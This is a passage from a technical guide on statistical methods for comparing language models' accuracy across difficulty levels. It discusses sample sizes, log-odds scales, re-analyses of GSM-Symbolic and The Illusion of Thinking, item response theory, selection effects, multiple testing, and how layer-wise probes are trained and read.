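Detecting A's 20-point drop alone takes about 60 items per stratum. Detecting the interaction takes about eight times as many, or 480, because its variance is about twice as large and its effect is half the size, which quadruples the required sample. If both models answer the same matched items and all the scores correlate at about 0.3, about 340 matched pairs are enough.

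*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, calculates how many items are needed to detect a simple gap between two models and can account for the difficulty the two models share. It cites Card and colleagues, who found that standard language test sets are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report.

### Drops on different scales

Even with unlimited data, the answer to "which model drops more?" can depend on the scale. Compare a fall from 98% to 90% with a fall from 60% to 45%:

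| Scale | 98% to 90% | 60% to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in percentage points | 8 | 15 |
| Fall in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1.69 | 0.61 |
| Share of accuracy kept | 92% | 75% |

The first fall is smaller in percentage points but larger in log-odds, because errors become five times as common. The right scale depends on the purpose. If the hypothesis is that the model follows a procedure with a fixed chance of error per step, the share of accuracy kept is the natural choice under the r^n model. Percentage points are better if the practical consequences of each error matter most.

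Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If model A starts above model B and ends below it, A drops further on any scale that keeps accuracies in the same order. The accuracies of the two models in this table never cross, so anyone claiming that one falls more has to state the scale.

### A regression for the whole design

A logistic regression can analyse all the items together. Let H be 1 for hard items and 0 for easy ones, and let M be 1 for model B and 0 for model A. Then

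ln(P / (1 − P)) = β0 + β1H + β2M + β3HM + u_t

The interaction coefficient β3 is zero if both models' log-odds fall by the same amount. In the example it is about 0.71, because A's log-odds fall by 1.35 and B's by 0.64. The term u_t allows template t to be easier or harder than average, which accounts for the correlation between variants of the same template.

This version still assumes that the hard setting lowers performance equally on every template. Adding a separate term for each template's drop relaxes that assumption. Where guessing matters, the formula should also include a chance floor, so that predicted accuracy levels off at chance rather than at zero.

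### The GSM-Symbolic dispute

These choices are central to a dispute about school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a public collection that many models have probably seen in training. They turned each problem into a template and filled it with 50 sets of new names and numbers, which produced 5,000 variants. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that language models do not perform formal reasoning.

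The score on the original problems comes from only 100 items. Llama3-8B-instruct got 74% of them right, which has a Wilson interval of 65–82%. Its scores on the 50 sets of variants ranged from about 69% to 81%, all inside that interval. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes this comparison for several models and tests each of the 25 models for a difference. Three did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference.

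But the direction of the changes was fairly consistent. The ICLR Blogposts analysis tested this with one model from each of seven families, since related models are not independent evidence. The p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) was 0.047 with the largest model in each family and 0.078 with the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general drop. The tests for individual models had to treat answers as independent because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not published results by template.

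Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported that scores varied more from set to set as problems became harder, and they took this as a sign that pattern matching was becoming more difficult. The binomial formula predicts such an increase for any model as its accuracy falls toward 50%. The standard deviation of a score on 100 independent items is 3.0 points at 90% accuracy, 4.6 at 70% and 5.0 at 50%.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and fitted a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each template. They measured uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeating the analysis on 2,000 random samples of templates drawn with replacement. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change between originals and variants.

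Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues added the sum of the base-10 logarithms of each question's numbers to the regression, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For those four, part of the apparent failure of reasoning may be ordinary difficulty with arithmetic on larger numbers.

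The next stage of their analysis is less convincing. Długosz and colleagues gave the eight models four other prompts, and five of the models no longer showed a significant change under any of them. They fitted each prompt separately and compared which results were significant, which is the same mistake as comparing A's significant drop with B's non-significant one. To show that a prompt altered the effect, they needed to test the interaction between prompt and variant. The eight models were also selected because their first results were significant, and chance alone would make some of those results shrink on a second test.

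One result from Mirzadeh and colleagues survived the re-analysis. Every model did significantly worse than on the original problems when they added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. The cause of this drop is uncertain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which tested newer models, found that the drop became drastically smaller after removing items in which the added information might reasonably affect the calculation. Neither the original analysis nor the re-analysis establishes whether the models reason, but the evidence for a general drop on the basic variants is much weaker than the original paper suggested.

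### A common scale for many strata

A test with dozens of strata would need a great many pairwise comparisons. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, places every model and every stratum on one scale instead. Nanda (2026), in *nocot-bench*, uses it for the No-Chain-of-thought Reasoning Index (NCRI), which appeared in September 2026 and measures how much reasoning a model can do without writing intermediate steps. The tasks include arithmetic, sudoku and shortest paths, in 19 domains. Nanda cuts them into 76 strata, which he calls rungs, and models the probability of a correct answer as

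P = c + (1 − c) · sigmoid(θ − b)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here θ is the model's ability, b is the rung's difficulty, and c is the rung's chance floor. Apart from the floor, this is a Rasch model, the simplest item response model. The published score is 100 + 14.43θ, so ten more points double the odds of solving a rung, ignoring guessing.

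Two arithmetic rungs from *The NCRI domains*, a guide to the tasks, show what the formula predicts:

| Operations in the expression | b | c | Accuracy at NCRI 100 | Accuracy at NCRI 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | −3.32 | 0.050 | 97% | over 99% |
| 8 to 12 | 3.68 | 0.083 | 11% | 49% |

Of the 76 rungs, 64 are "sealed": every model answers them, and their average difficulty defines a score of 100. The other 12 are harder, and only the top 35 models attempted them. Nanda chose these 12 from 24 hard candidates, admitting a rung only if at least two models scored significantly above its floor (p < 0.05, one-sided exact test). Each of the 12 rejected candidates had just one such model.

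On a rung of 20 items with a floor of 10%, a model needs five correct answers to pass this test. If 35 independent models each had a true 10% chance per item, at least two would pass about 45% of the time. The rule is stricter than this in practice because the floor is the share of items with the most common answer, and blind guessing, which doesn't favor that answer, should score lower. With a 5% chance per item, at least two of 35 models would pass less than 1% of the time.

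These measured floors can be far above the nominal ones. In one task the model tracks a number between 1 and 20, so the nominal floor is 5%. But the hardest sealed rung of that task has only 14 items, and four of them share an answer, so its measured floor is 28.6%.

The index scores an answer as wrong if the model reasoned before giving it, even if the answer is correct. A low score can therefore reflect a model's failure to suppress its reasoning as well as a lack of ability. Failed connections, cut-off replies and empty replies count as missing. *nocot-bench* advises reporting two values, one that counts invalid replies as wrong and one that excludes them. It also warns that a missing count of reasoning tokens does not prove that a model did not reason.

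The main limitation of a Rasch model for studying mechanisms is that its difficulty parameter b is the same for every language model, so it assumes that the rungs have the same order of difficulty for all of them. Without chance floors, the estimate of θ depends only on how many items a language model solves, not on which ones. A slip-prone procedure would therefore receive the same θ as number-stringing if it solved as many problems, even if its correct answers were spread evenly over additions and subtractions and those of number-stringing were not.

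The difference would appear as misfit, the gap between a model's observed accuracy on a rung and the accuracy the formula predicts. Number-stringing would produce higher accuracy than predicted on additions and lower accuracy on subtractions. But misfit is hard to detect on small rungs. With 14 items and a predicted accuracy of 50%, chance alone produces gaps of up to 26 points in most tests, so researchers would have to pool many rungs that share a feature. Nanda published every answer for four models, including GPT-6 Astra, but only samples for the other 280, so outsiders can fully check misfit only for those four.

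Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of items in 25 benchmarks with a Rasch model, using 12 language models for most of the benchmarks. In eight benchmarks, at least one stretch covering a tenth or more of the difficulty scale contained no items. They prove that an improvement confined to such a gap can go undetected however often researchers repeat the test. Similarly, if accuracy collapses between six and seven steps, a test with strata only at four and ten steps cannot locate the collapse.

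### Analysing only the correct answers

Researchers who study mechanisms often keep only the items that a model answered correctly, because it seems pointless to look for a successful calculation behind a wrong answer. This changes the mix of items. Let C be 1 when the answer is correct, and let A be 1 when the item passes some other test, such as a check on the model's reasoning. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the size of the resulting shift. The pass rate among correct answers is E[AC]/E[C], so its difference from the overall pass rate is

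E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The shift is zero only if passing is uncorrelated with being correct.

Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems with several dependent steps, then changed one intermediate value and checked whether the new answer was right for the changed problem. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 passed on 507 of 1,000 problems (50.7%). It had answered 515 of the original problems correctly and passed on 299 of those (58.1%), so counting only those problems raised its pass rate by 7.4 percentage points. The pass rate also rose for the three other models that made errors, but the increase was clearly above zero for only one of them.

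The filter distorts comparisons across strata because it removes more hard problems than easy ones. It kept 75% of GLM-5.3's problems with one operation that could be changed and 36% of those with eight. Between these two strata, the pass rate fell from 92% to 41% over all problems, but only from 94% to 50% over the correctly answered ones. The filter made the decline look about seven points smaller.

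Pan and Pan attribute 43% of the 7.4-point shift to differences between strata in the number of operations. The rest arose within strata, so comparing only items with the same number of operations would not remove it. They recommend using every item where the outcome can be measured. This also suits probes, which can read a model's hidden states whether or not its answer is correct.

### Multiple tests and advance plans

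An analysis of a 28-layer model over five strata can involve 140 tests. If no real effect exists, about seven will still give p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against even one false positive. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m.

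Of the p-values 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, one is significant after Bonferroni correction, two after Holm and four after Benjamini-Hochberg. *evalci* applies Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg to every comparison between models, including those a researcher might otherwise not report.

Reporting only the best layer hides how many layers researchers tested. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 50% at each of 28 layers and researchers measure it on 100 items. If the measurement errors were independent across layers, the best layer would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the best score is inflated by less than this, but researchers should still choose the layer on one set of items and measure its accuracy on another.

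Pre-registration means writing down the analysis before seeing the results. For a comparison across strata, the plan should name the main interaction, its scale, the number of items per cell, the treatment of invalid replies, the correction for multiple tests and the rule for choosing a layer. Pan and Pan specified one main test in advance, pooling four models, and treated the results for each model as descriptive. Długosz and colleagues changed their method because of problems with the original and comments from reviewers. They disclose the change, which matters because the original method found significant results for ten models and the new one for eight.

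Showing that two models' accuracy drops equally requires a separate plan, since a non-significant difference may mean only that the test was too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence bounds, fixed in advance, to set the largest difference that still counts as negligible. If two models had accuracies like those of models A and B but equal true drops, a test would need about 2,100 items per cell to have 80% power to show that the drops differ by less than five points.

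## Why a drop on hard items does not identify the mechanism

A model that never carries out the steps can produce exactly the same accuracy curve as one that carries them out and sometimes slips. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on a share c of the items with n steps, and the model guesses on the rest. With chance floor g,

accuracy = c + (1 − c)g

This is the formula for the step-by-step procedure with c in place of r^n. If c equals r^n at every n, the two curves are identical, so no amount of data on accuracy by number of steps can distinguish the mechanisms.

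Such a match is unsurprising when each extra step brings the same risk of breaking a shortcut. The shortcut's coverage then falls geometrically, as does the success rate of a procedure with a constant risk of error per step. In the problems that Lin and colleagues used, a quarter of the equations after the first subtract a variable, so number-stringing covers about 0.75^(n − 1) of the items with n steps, from 75% at two steps to 32% at five. A procedure that always got the first step right and each later step with probability 0.75 would succeed equally often.

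### Which items fail, and how

The two mechanisms can have the same accuracy but fail on different items. Suppose a procedure and a shortcut each solve 74% of ten-step problems, ignoring guesses, and both are tested on a second version of every problem with new letters. If the procedure's errors are random, it will fail both versions of about 7% of the problems (0.26 × 0.26). The shortcut will fail both versions of 26%, because it fails on the same problems each time.

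Repeated failure alone is weak evidence that a model uses a shortcut, because some problems, such as those with large digits, may also be harder for a model that follows a procedure. The evidence is stronger if the failures share the feature that breaks the shortcut. For number-stringing in the running example, that means the model fails on a = k − b when d2 is not 0 and succeeds when d2 is 0.

Wrong answers are more informative still. For a = 5 − b, b = 1 + 2, the correct answer is 2, and different faults lead to different digits:

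| Fault | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One step off by one | 1 or 3 | ±1 |
| b correct, but added to 5 | 8 | +6, twice b |
| Numbers strung together | 6 | +4, twice d2 |
| Guess | Any digit | No pattern |

For a = k − b, number-stringing always gives an answer that is off by twice d2, too high when b is a sum and too low when b is a difference. A single wrong digit can have several causes, but researchers can check whether the errors grow with d2, with b or with neither over many problems.

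If the model must answer with a single digit, this check works on 180 of the 495 incongruent problems, because on the others the shortcut gives a negative or two-digit result. A model that picks a wrong digit at random will match the shortcut's answer one time in nine, so if 8 of 20 wrong answers match it, chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.001).

Although a match of this kind is good evidence for a particular shortcut, failing to find one is poor evidence that the model follows a procedure. An off-by-one slip in a procedure produces near misses, but so would a bag of heuristics that includes rules about the range of the result.

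### High accuracy at every level

If a shortcut covers every item at every difficulty level, c is always 1 and accuracy stays at 100%. Number-stringing would do this on chains of any length, as long as they never subtract a variable. So the absence of a drop doesn't show that a model computes its answers either.

In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) ran into this problem with a benchmark for reasoning without a chain of thought. The model has to show its conclusion by the language it replies in. In one item, it must reply in English if 2 + 5 is greater than 4 + 7, and in another language if 4 + 7 is greater. To vary difficulty, they wrote 500 further items with increasingly large numbers, in which the model must reply in English if A + B equals C and in a given other language if it doesn't. C was always wrong by about 20%.

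GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4% on these items, with a drop of 5.9% as the numbers grew. GPT-4o mini averaged 85.8%, with a drop of 9.9%. Hagendorff and Fabi attribute GPT-4.5's nearly flat curve to real capacity and suspect that GPT-4o mini used shortcuts, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out heuristics. The curves alone don't justify explaining the two models differently. A model that always switched language would score 100% without adding the numbers, because C was never the true sum. A rough estimate of the sum would also be enough to reject C.

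Hagendorff and Fabi had reason to doubt GPT-4o mini, which scored only 39.9% on the main benchmark. They also ran a control on 800 items where English was the correct choice, and the models averaged 86.5%. They take this as evidence against shortcuts. But models tend to reply in the language of the prompt, so a model that had not solved the problem could also do well on this control. A more informative test would present each sum twice, once with the true total and once with a false one, and count it as solved only if the model chose the right language both times.

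### Labels that do not order the items

Comparing accuracy across difficulty levels also assumes that the hard items are harder for the model, which human labels may not guarantee. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) introduced a test of 406 questions on Indian financial regulation, labeled by the number of reasoning steps they need. The 160 easy questions need one step, the 182 medium questions need several clauses or a calculation, and the 64 hard questions involve several documents or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only 3 of 12 models. If the labels carried no information and the three accuracies came in random order, one in six models, or 2 of the 12, would be expected to show a steady fall.

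Pall concludes that the labels are at fault. Noise probably contributed, because with 64 hard items chance alone can move a model's accuracy by about ten percentage points either way. Even so, these labels would have given a researcher no sound basis for interpreting a drop or the lack of one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, from 83.1% to 68.8%, and the scoring rule, which compares each answer with a reference text, may explain part of the drop. Under this rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.1% overall and ranked tenth of the twelve models. When another language model judged the answers instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with 94.8%. If its answers to hard questions differed more from the reference wording, its measured accuracy would fall even if its reasoning were no worse.

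Limits on answer length can also lower accuracy on hard items. A calculation with many steps takes more room to write out, so a tight limit could cut off mainly the hard answers. Most of the models had limits between 200 and 2,048 tokens. Pall reran eleven models with the same limit of 512 tokens. Accuracy changed by at most 4.2 percentage points for ten of them, but rose by 10.6 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The cause is uncertain because the rerun changed other settings too.

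Human difficulty labels can match how hard problems are for models. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy fell as the difficulty rating rose in DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and that a probe could predict the rating from hidden states. Researchers need to check for each dataset and set of models that the items labelled harder are harder for the models.

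### Strata built from the models' own scores

An obvious remedy is to call an item hard if models often get it wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, did this for 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Four models answered each question ten times using search tools. Mehta averaged the results over the models and called 132 questions easy (above 80% correct), 32 medium and 36 hard (below 40%).

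It was reasonable to use these strata to check whether consistent behaviour goes with correct answers among questions of similar difficulty. But they could not support a claim that accuracy drops on hard items, because the definition of "hard" guarantees that drop whether the models computed, recalled or guessed.

Sorting by measured scores can also cause regression to the mean. Suppose every question has a true accuracy of 70%, and researchers sort the questions after four attempts at each. About 8% of the questions will have at most one correct answer and go into the hard stratum, where the average score will be 23%. About 24% will have four correct answers and go into the easy stratum, where every score is 100%. In a second round of attempts, both strata will average about 70%. Mehta had 40 attempts per question, so this effect should be much smaller there.

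Grading errors are also more common among hard items, because an item with a faulty answer key looks difficult. In three of the four models, consistent behaviour was associated with lower accuracy on the hard questions, the reverse of the usual pattern. Mehta examined the 52 cases where a model behaved consistently on a hard question but was marked wrong. In about 30% of them, the answer was right but worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". The reversal disappeared under a more lenient comparison.

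Researchers can avoid the circularity by defining difficulty with the task generator's settings, or by sorting the items with one set of models and testing another. Using separate models doesn't fix faulty answer keys, because any model that answers those items correctly is marked wrong.

### One measure in two domains

Measuring complexity from a question's text avoids this circularity, but the measure may not mean the same thing in every subject. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) examined this in MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models and related it to nine features of the text. One was entity density, the share of the text made up of names of people, places and similar items.

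In STEM subjects, a one standard deviation increase in entity density was associated with a 0.14 standard deviation increase in difficulty, but in other subjects there was almost no association. This difference between STEM and other subjects was the only one of the nine contrasts that remained significant after all corrections for multiple tests and for the grouping of questions by subject. A joint test of all nine was inconclusive (p = 0.060).

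Paquin and Jain suggest that names add constraints to a scientific problem but help a model retrieve facts in other subjects. The slopes support the first claim but not the second, because questions with more names should be easier if names help retrieval, and they were not. Whatever the explanation, a test that defined "hard" by entity density would separate easy from hard questions in physics but not in history, so a difference between the two drops in accuracy would not show how models reason in either subject.

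The study also shows how guessing can make accuracy drop less for weak models than for strong ones. Weak models already score close to the 25% floor from guessing, so they have little accuracy to lose. Stronger models seemed to lose more accuracy as a question's estimated reasoning depth increased, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the slope. However, the correlation was −0.90 when Paquin and Jain simulated models in which depth had no extra effect on the stronger ones. Once the analysis accounted for the floor, stronger models still declined more steeply, but only slightly.

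### A change of strategy within one test

A model can also use a procedure on easy items and something else on hard ones. Let m be the share of items of length n on which it attempts the procedure, and suppose it guesses on the rest. Then

(accuracy − g) / (1 − g) = m × r^n

The accuracy curve shows only the product of the share of items the model attempts and its accuracy on those items. If the corrected accuracy is 0.5 at ten steps, the model may attempt every item and get each step right with probability 0.933, or it may attempt only half of the items and make no errors on them.

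In *RELIC* (2026), Petty, Hu and colleagues found signs of such a change. They gave eight models sets of rules for building strings of symbols and asked whether the rules could produce a particular string. The 200 rule sets had up to 500 rules of each kind, and the strings had up to 50 symbols. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Every model's accuracy fell to near chance on the largest rule sets.

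For the three models in the GPT-4.1 series, which show their chain of thought, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify each response as rule-based or heuristic. The rule-based share peaked on short strings and then fell quickly as strings got longer. The length of the chain of thought peaked at a similar point, roughly 10% of the permitted length, and then declined, although a correct method needs more steps for longer strings. Some heuristic responses were correct by luck. One correctly rejected a string because it lacked a symbol that did not appear in the rules.

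The two smaller GPT-4.1 models also answered "yes" more often as the strings grew longer, and at 50 symbols they did so almost every time. Their accuracy was therefore high on strings that the rules allow and low on the others, which overall accuracy does not show. Researchers can detect this bias by reporting accuracy separately for the two groups.

The evidence that the GPT-4.1 models change strategy is fairly direct because their chain of thought is visible. But a written chain of thought is an imperfect record of what a model does. GPT-4, for example, often gave the right answer to a cipher after writing wrong letters in its reasoning. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini is hidden, so Petty and colleagues infer the same change from token counts alone.

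### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a much-discussed paper by Apple researchers, several of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, bases its argument on accuracy curves. It used four puzzles of adjustable size to test models that write a long chain of thought. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

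Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to near zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened from about seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were well below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. River Crossing with a three-person boat has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted every attempt at those puzzles as a failure. Lawsen also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions approach the output limit and that models sometimes stop early to keep an answer short. Lawsen also discusses the argument that small errors compound, so a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would have less than a 37%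 chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. Lawsen does not accept this as a fundamental limit, because it assumes that models cannot recognise their own limitations and adapt to them.

The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves out the unsolvable puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The remaining objection about output limits is weak. By Lawsen's own estimate, the 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, but most models collapsed before nine. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Deliberately shortening the answer would not explain these early errors, because a model can do that without first making an illegal move.

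Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, but in too few trials for a firm result. Standard programs for this puzzle are probably in the training text, so a model could write one from memory. Even if the model understands the program, writing the rule is a different task from applying it 255 times without an error.

Compounding errors are a more serious alternative. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and none with nine. If it made each move correctly with a constant probability of 0.9933, it would succeed 81% of the time with five disks, 43% with seven, 18% with eight and 3% with nine. At a 3% success rate, 25 attempts would all fail nearly half the time. Because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, a constant error rate per move looks like a sudden collapse when accuracy is plotted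 against the number of disks.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed at temperature zero. That makes random sampling an unlikely cause, but a model can make mistakes without random sampling. This test has only one starting position for each number of disks, so repeated runs at temperature zero should be nearly identical and provide little more evidence than a single run.

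The position of the first error is better evidence. If a model gets each move right with the same probability r, its first error comes after 1/(1 − r) moves on average, provided the solution is long enough. But in some cases, models failed before move 50 with 12 disks and got past move 100 with ten. This suggests that reliability depended on puzzle size, although the position of the first error varies so much that establishing a difference takes many runs.

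Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models algorithms for two of the puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and accuracy hardly changed. For Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps, not just finding them. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence of this because that algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks when they fail, so a model following it would still have to search for the solution.

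Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ten trials per setting. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. This is further evidence against output limits as the cause, but it doesn't test compounding errors, because the model still had to get every move right across all stages.

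Their River Crossing results show that size can be a poor predictor of difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. With four seats, the solver can repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. A three-person boat allows far fewer safe moves, and the solver has to find the right sequence. Larger versions of a puzzle may also be rarer in the training text, which Shojaee and colleagues suggest as a reason for the early failures in River Crossing.

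The collapse in the Tower of Hanoi was therefore probably real for these models, all from 2025 or earlier, and output limits do not explain it. We still don't know whether it came from accumulated errors, a change of strategy or a lack of familiar examples. Researchers could test this by starting the model from correct positions at many points in the solution and asking only for the next move. If accuracy per move is the same with five disks as with ten, accumulated errors can explain the collapse. If accuracy is lower with ten, the model is doing something different on the larger puzzles.

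### Crossing the number of steps with congruence

The curves at the start of this section are equal because the shortcut gives the right answer on a smaller share of items as n grows. A task generator can prevent this by producing the same share of congruent items at every length. Relying on the shortcut would then produce a flat curve, so any fall with n must have another cause. The accuracy gap between congruent and incongruent items at each length measures how much the shortcut contributes.

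In the running example this leaves one confound, because every item that is incongruent for number-stringing subtracts a variable, and that step may be harder for a procedure too. Zeros help here. Four problems with the same k and b are enough to show the idea:

| | b = 3 + 0 | b = 1 + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 5 + b | Congruent | Congruent |
| a = 5 − b | Congruent | Incongruent |

A step-by-step model may do worse on subtraction than on addition, and better on 3 + 0 than on 1 + 2. If its steps are independent, these effects multiply, so moving from 3 + 0 to 1 + 2 should reduce accuracy by the same proportion for addition and subtraction. Number-stringing, in contrast, fails only on a = 5 − b, b = 1 + 2. Detecting this interaction takes many items, but only 60 of the 330 additions with a matching subtraction have d2 = 0, though longer chains would provide more of them.

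The same approach can separate other factors that usually change together, such as the number of steps and the length of the prompt, or the number of decisions and the length of the answer. It works only for factors and shortcuts that researchers have thought to vary, and a model with a large enough set of heuristics would still pass these tests.

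## How a layer-wise probe is trained and read

A probe offers a more direct check than accuracy, because it tests whether b itself can be read from the model's hidden states.

The method comes from research on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to each layer of a trained network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output.

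Hou and colleagues later adapted the idea to reasoning in language models. Their probe used attention weights instead of hidden states. These weights control how much each token position draws on earlier ones. They trained GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the attention weights which numbers were among the k smallest. A score of 0 means the classifier did no better than it would with a randomly initialized network, and 100 is perfect. For k = 2, the score was 6 before this training and 94 after it.

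### Training a probe

For the running example, the procedure has five steps.

1. Choose an intermediate value. Here it is b, which can be any digit from 0 to 9.
2. Choose a token position. In "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3; a = ?", the earliest useful one is the token "3".
3. Run the model on several thousand problems and save the hidden state at that position after every layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, this gives 28 vectors per problem, each containing 3,584 numbers.
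4. For each layer, train a separate classifier to predict b from the saved vectors. The model itself does not change.
5. Score each classifier on problems from templates that it did not see in training, and plot accuracy against layer.

The chance floor for b is 18%, not 10%, because always guessing 0 would be right for 18% of the 1,210 problems. Small values of b are more common because they leave more choices for k, and b is 9 in only 2% of the problems.

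The usual classifier is a multinomial logistic probe. It gives each candidate value c a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

z_c = w_c · h + o_c

P(b = c | h) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here h is the hidden state, w_c is a list of weights as long as h, and o_c is an offset. The dot product w_c · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise the loss, the average of −ln P(b = correct value | h) over the training problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, each probe has 10 × 3,584 + 10 = 35,850 weights and offsets.

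To see the formula at work, suppose that one number in h, called x, equals b, and that the probe ignores the rest. The weights 2c and offsets −c² then give the right prediction, because 2cx − c² is largest when c equals x. For b = 2 + 3, x is 5:

| Candidate value c | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 10c − c² | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 |
| Probability | 1% | 21% | 56% | 21% | 1% |

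The probe predicts 5, with a loss of −ln 0.56, or about 0.57. Doubling all the weights and offsets would raise the probability of 5 to 79% without changing the prediction. A real hidden state encodes a digit across many numbers, but the calculation is the same.

### Choices that change the result

Before the token "3", a probe can only guess b from the first digit, the sign and the equation for a, so a near-perfect score there would point to a mistake in the data. After that token, the model may form b immediately or only at the end of the prompt, so a researcher who tests only one position can miss it.

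The split between training and test problems also matters, because only 110 expressions can define b. In a random split, "b = 2 + 3" will appear in both sets with different letters. The probe can then memorize that 2 + 3 goes with 5 and get a high test score even if the model never adds. Splitting by template keeps all the lettered versions of a problem together. But "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3" and "a = 4 + b, b = 2 + 3" are different templates, so 2 + 3 can still appear in both sets.

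Kudo and colleagues avoid this by keeping every expression in the test set out of the training set. In describing this rule, they do not mention mirrored pairs such as 2 + 3 and 3 + 2, which a stricter split would keep in the same set. Splitting by expression also reduces the effective sample size. If a fifth of the 110 expressions go into the test set, even 2,000 test problems contain only 22 different calculations for b.

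Whether a probe finds anything can depend on its form. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) compared four forms on three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time. Each probe used the hidden state at the equals sign to predict the first digit the model was about to write.

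- The linear regression probe computes a single number, w · h + o, and rounds it to the nearest digit.
- The circular probe projects h onto a plane and converts the angle θ of the resulting point into a digit, 10θ/2π.
- The logistic probe uses a separate set of weights for each digit, as in the formula above.
- The multilayer probe is a small neural network with 512 hidden units.

In the last four or five of the model's 26 layers, the circular, logistic and multilayer probes were right about 92% of the time. The regression probe, which Sun, Stolfo and Sachan call "the linear probe", did poorly in every layer. The digit is still linearly readable, since the logistic probe is also linear in h. Regression needs the digits to lie in order along a line, and in the deeper layers they lie roughly in a circle. A logistic probe can still tell them apart because each digit's weights can point to a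 different part of the circle.

The kind of probe can also change the shape of the curve for the same hidden states. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained three kinds of probe on hidden states from 25 models to predict grammatical features of words, such as tense and number. Linear and multilayer probes were mostly 90–100% accurate at every depth. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored 65–90% and got worse in later layers. If the researchers had used only random forests, they might have concluded that the later layers lose this information.

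Li and Subramani also measure what they call the linear separability gap, which is the accuracy of a non-linear probe minus that of a linear one. A large gap suggests that the information is present but not in a form that a weighted sum can extract. However, a flexible probe may do the task itself. For example, a multilayer probe that can read d1, d2 and the sign could learn to add. Researchers who want to know what the model has computed therefore usually prefer linear probes.

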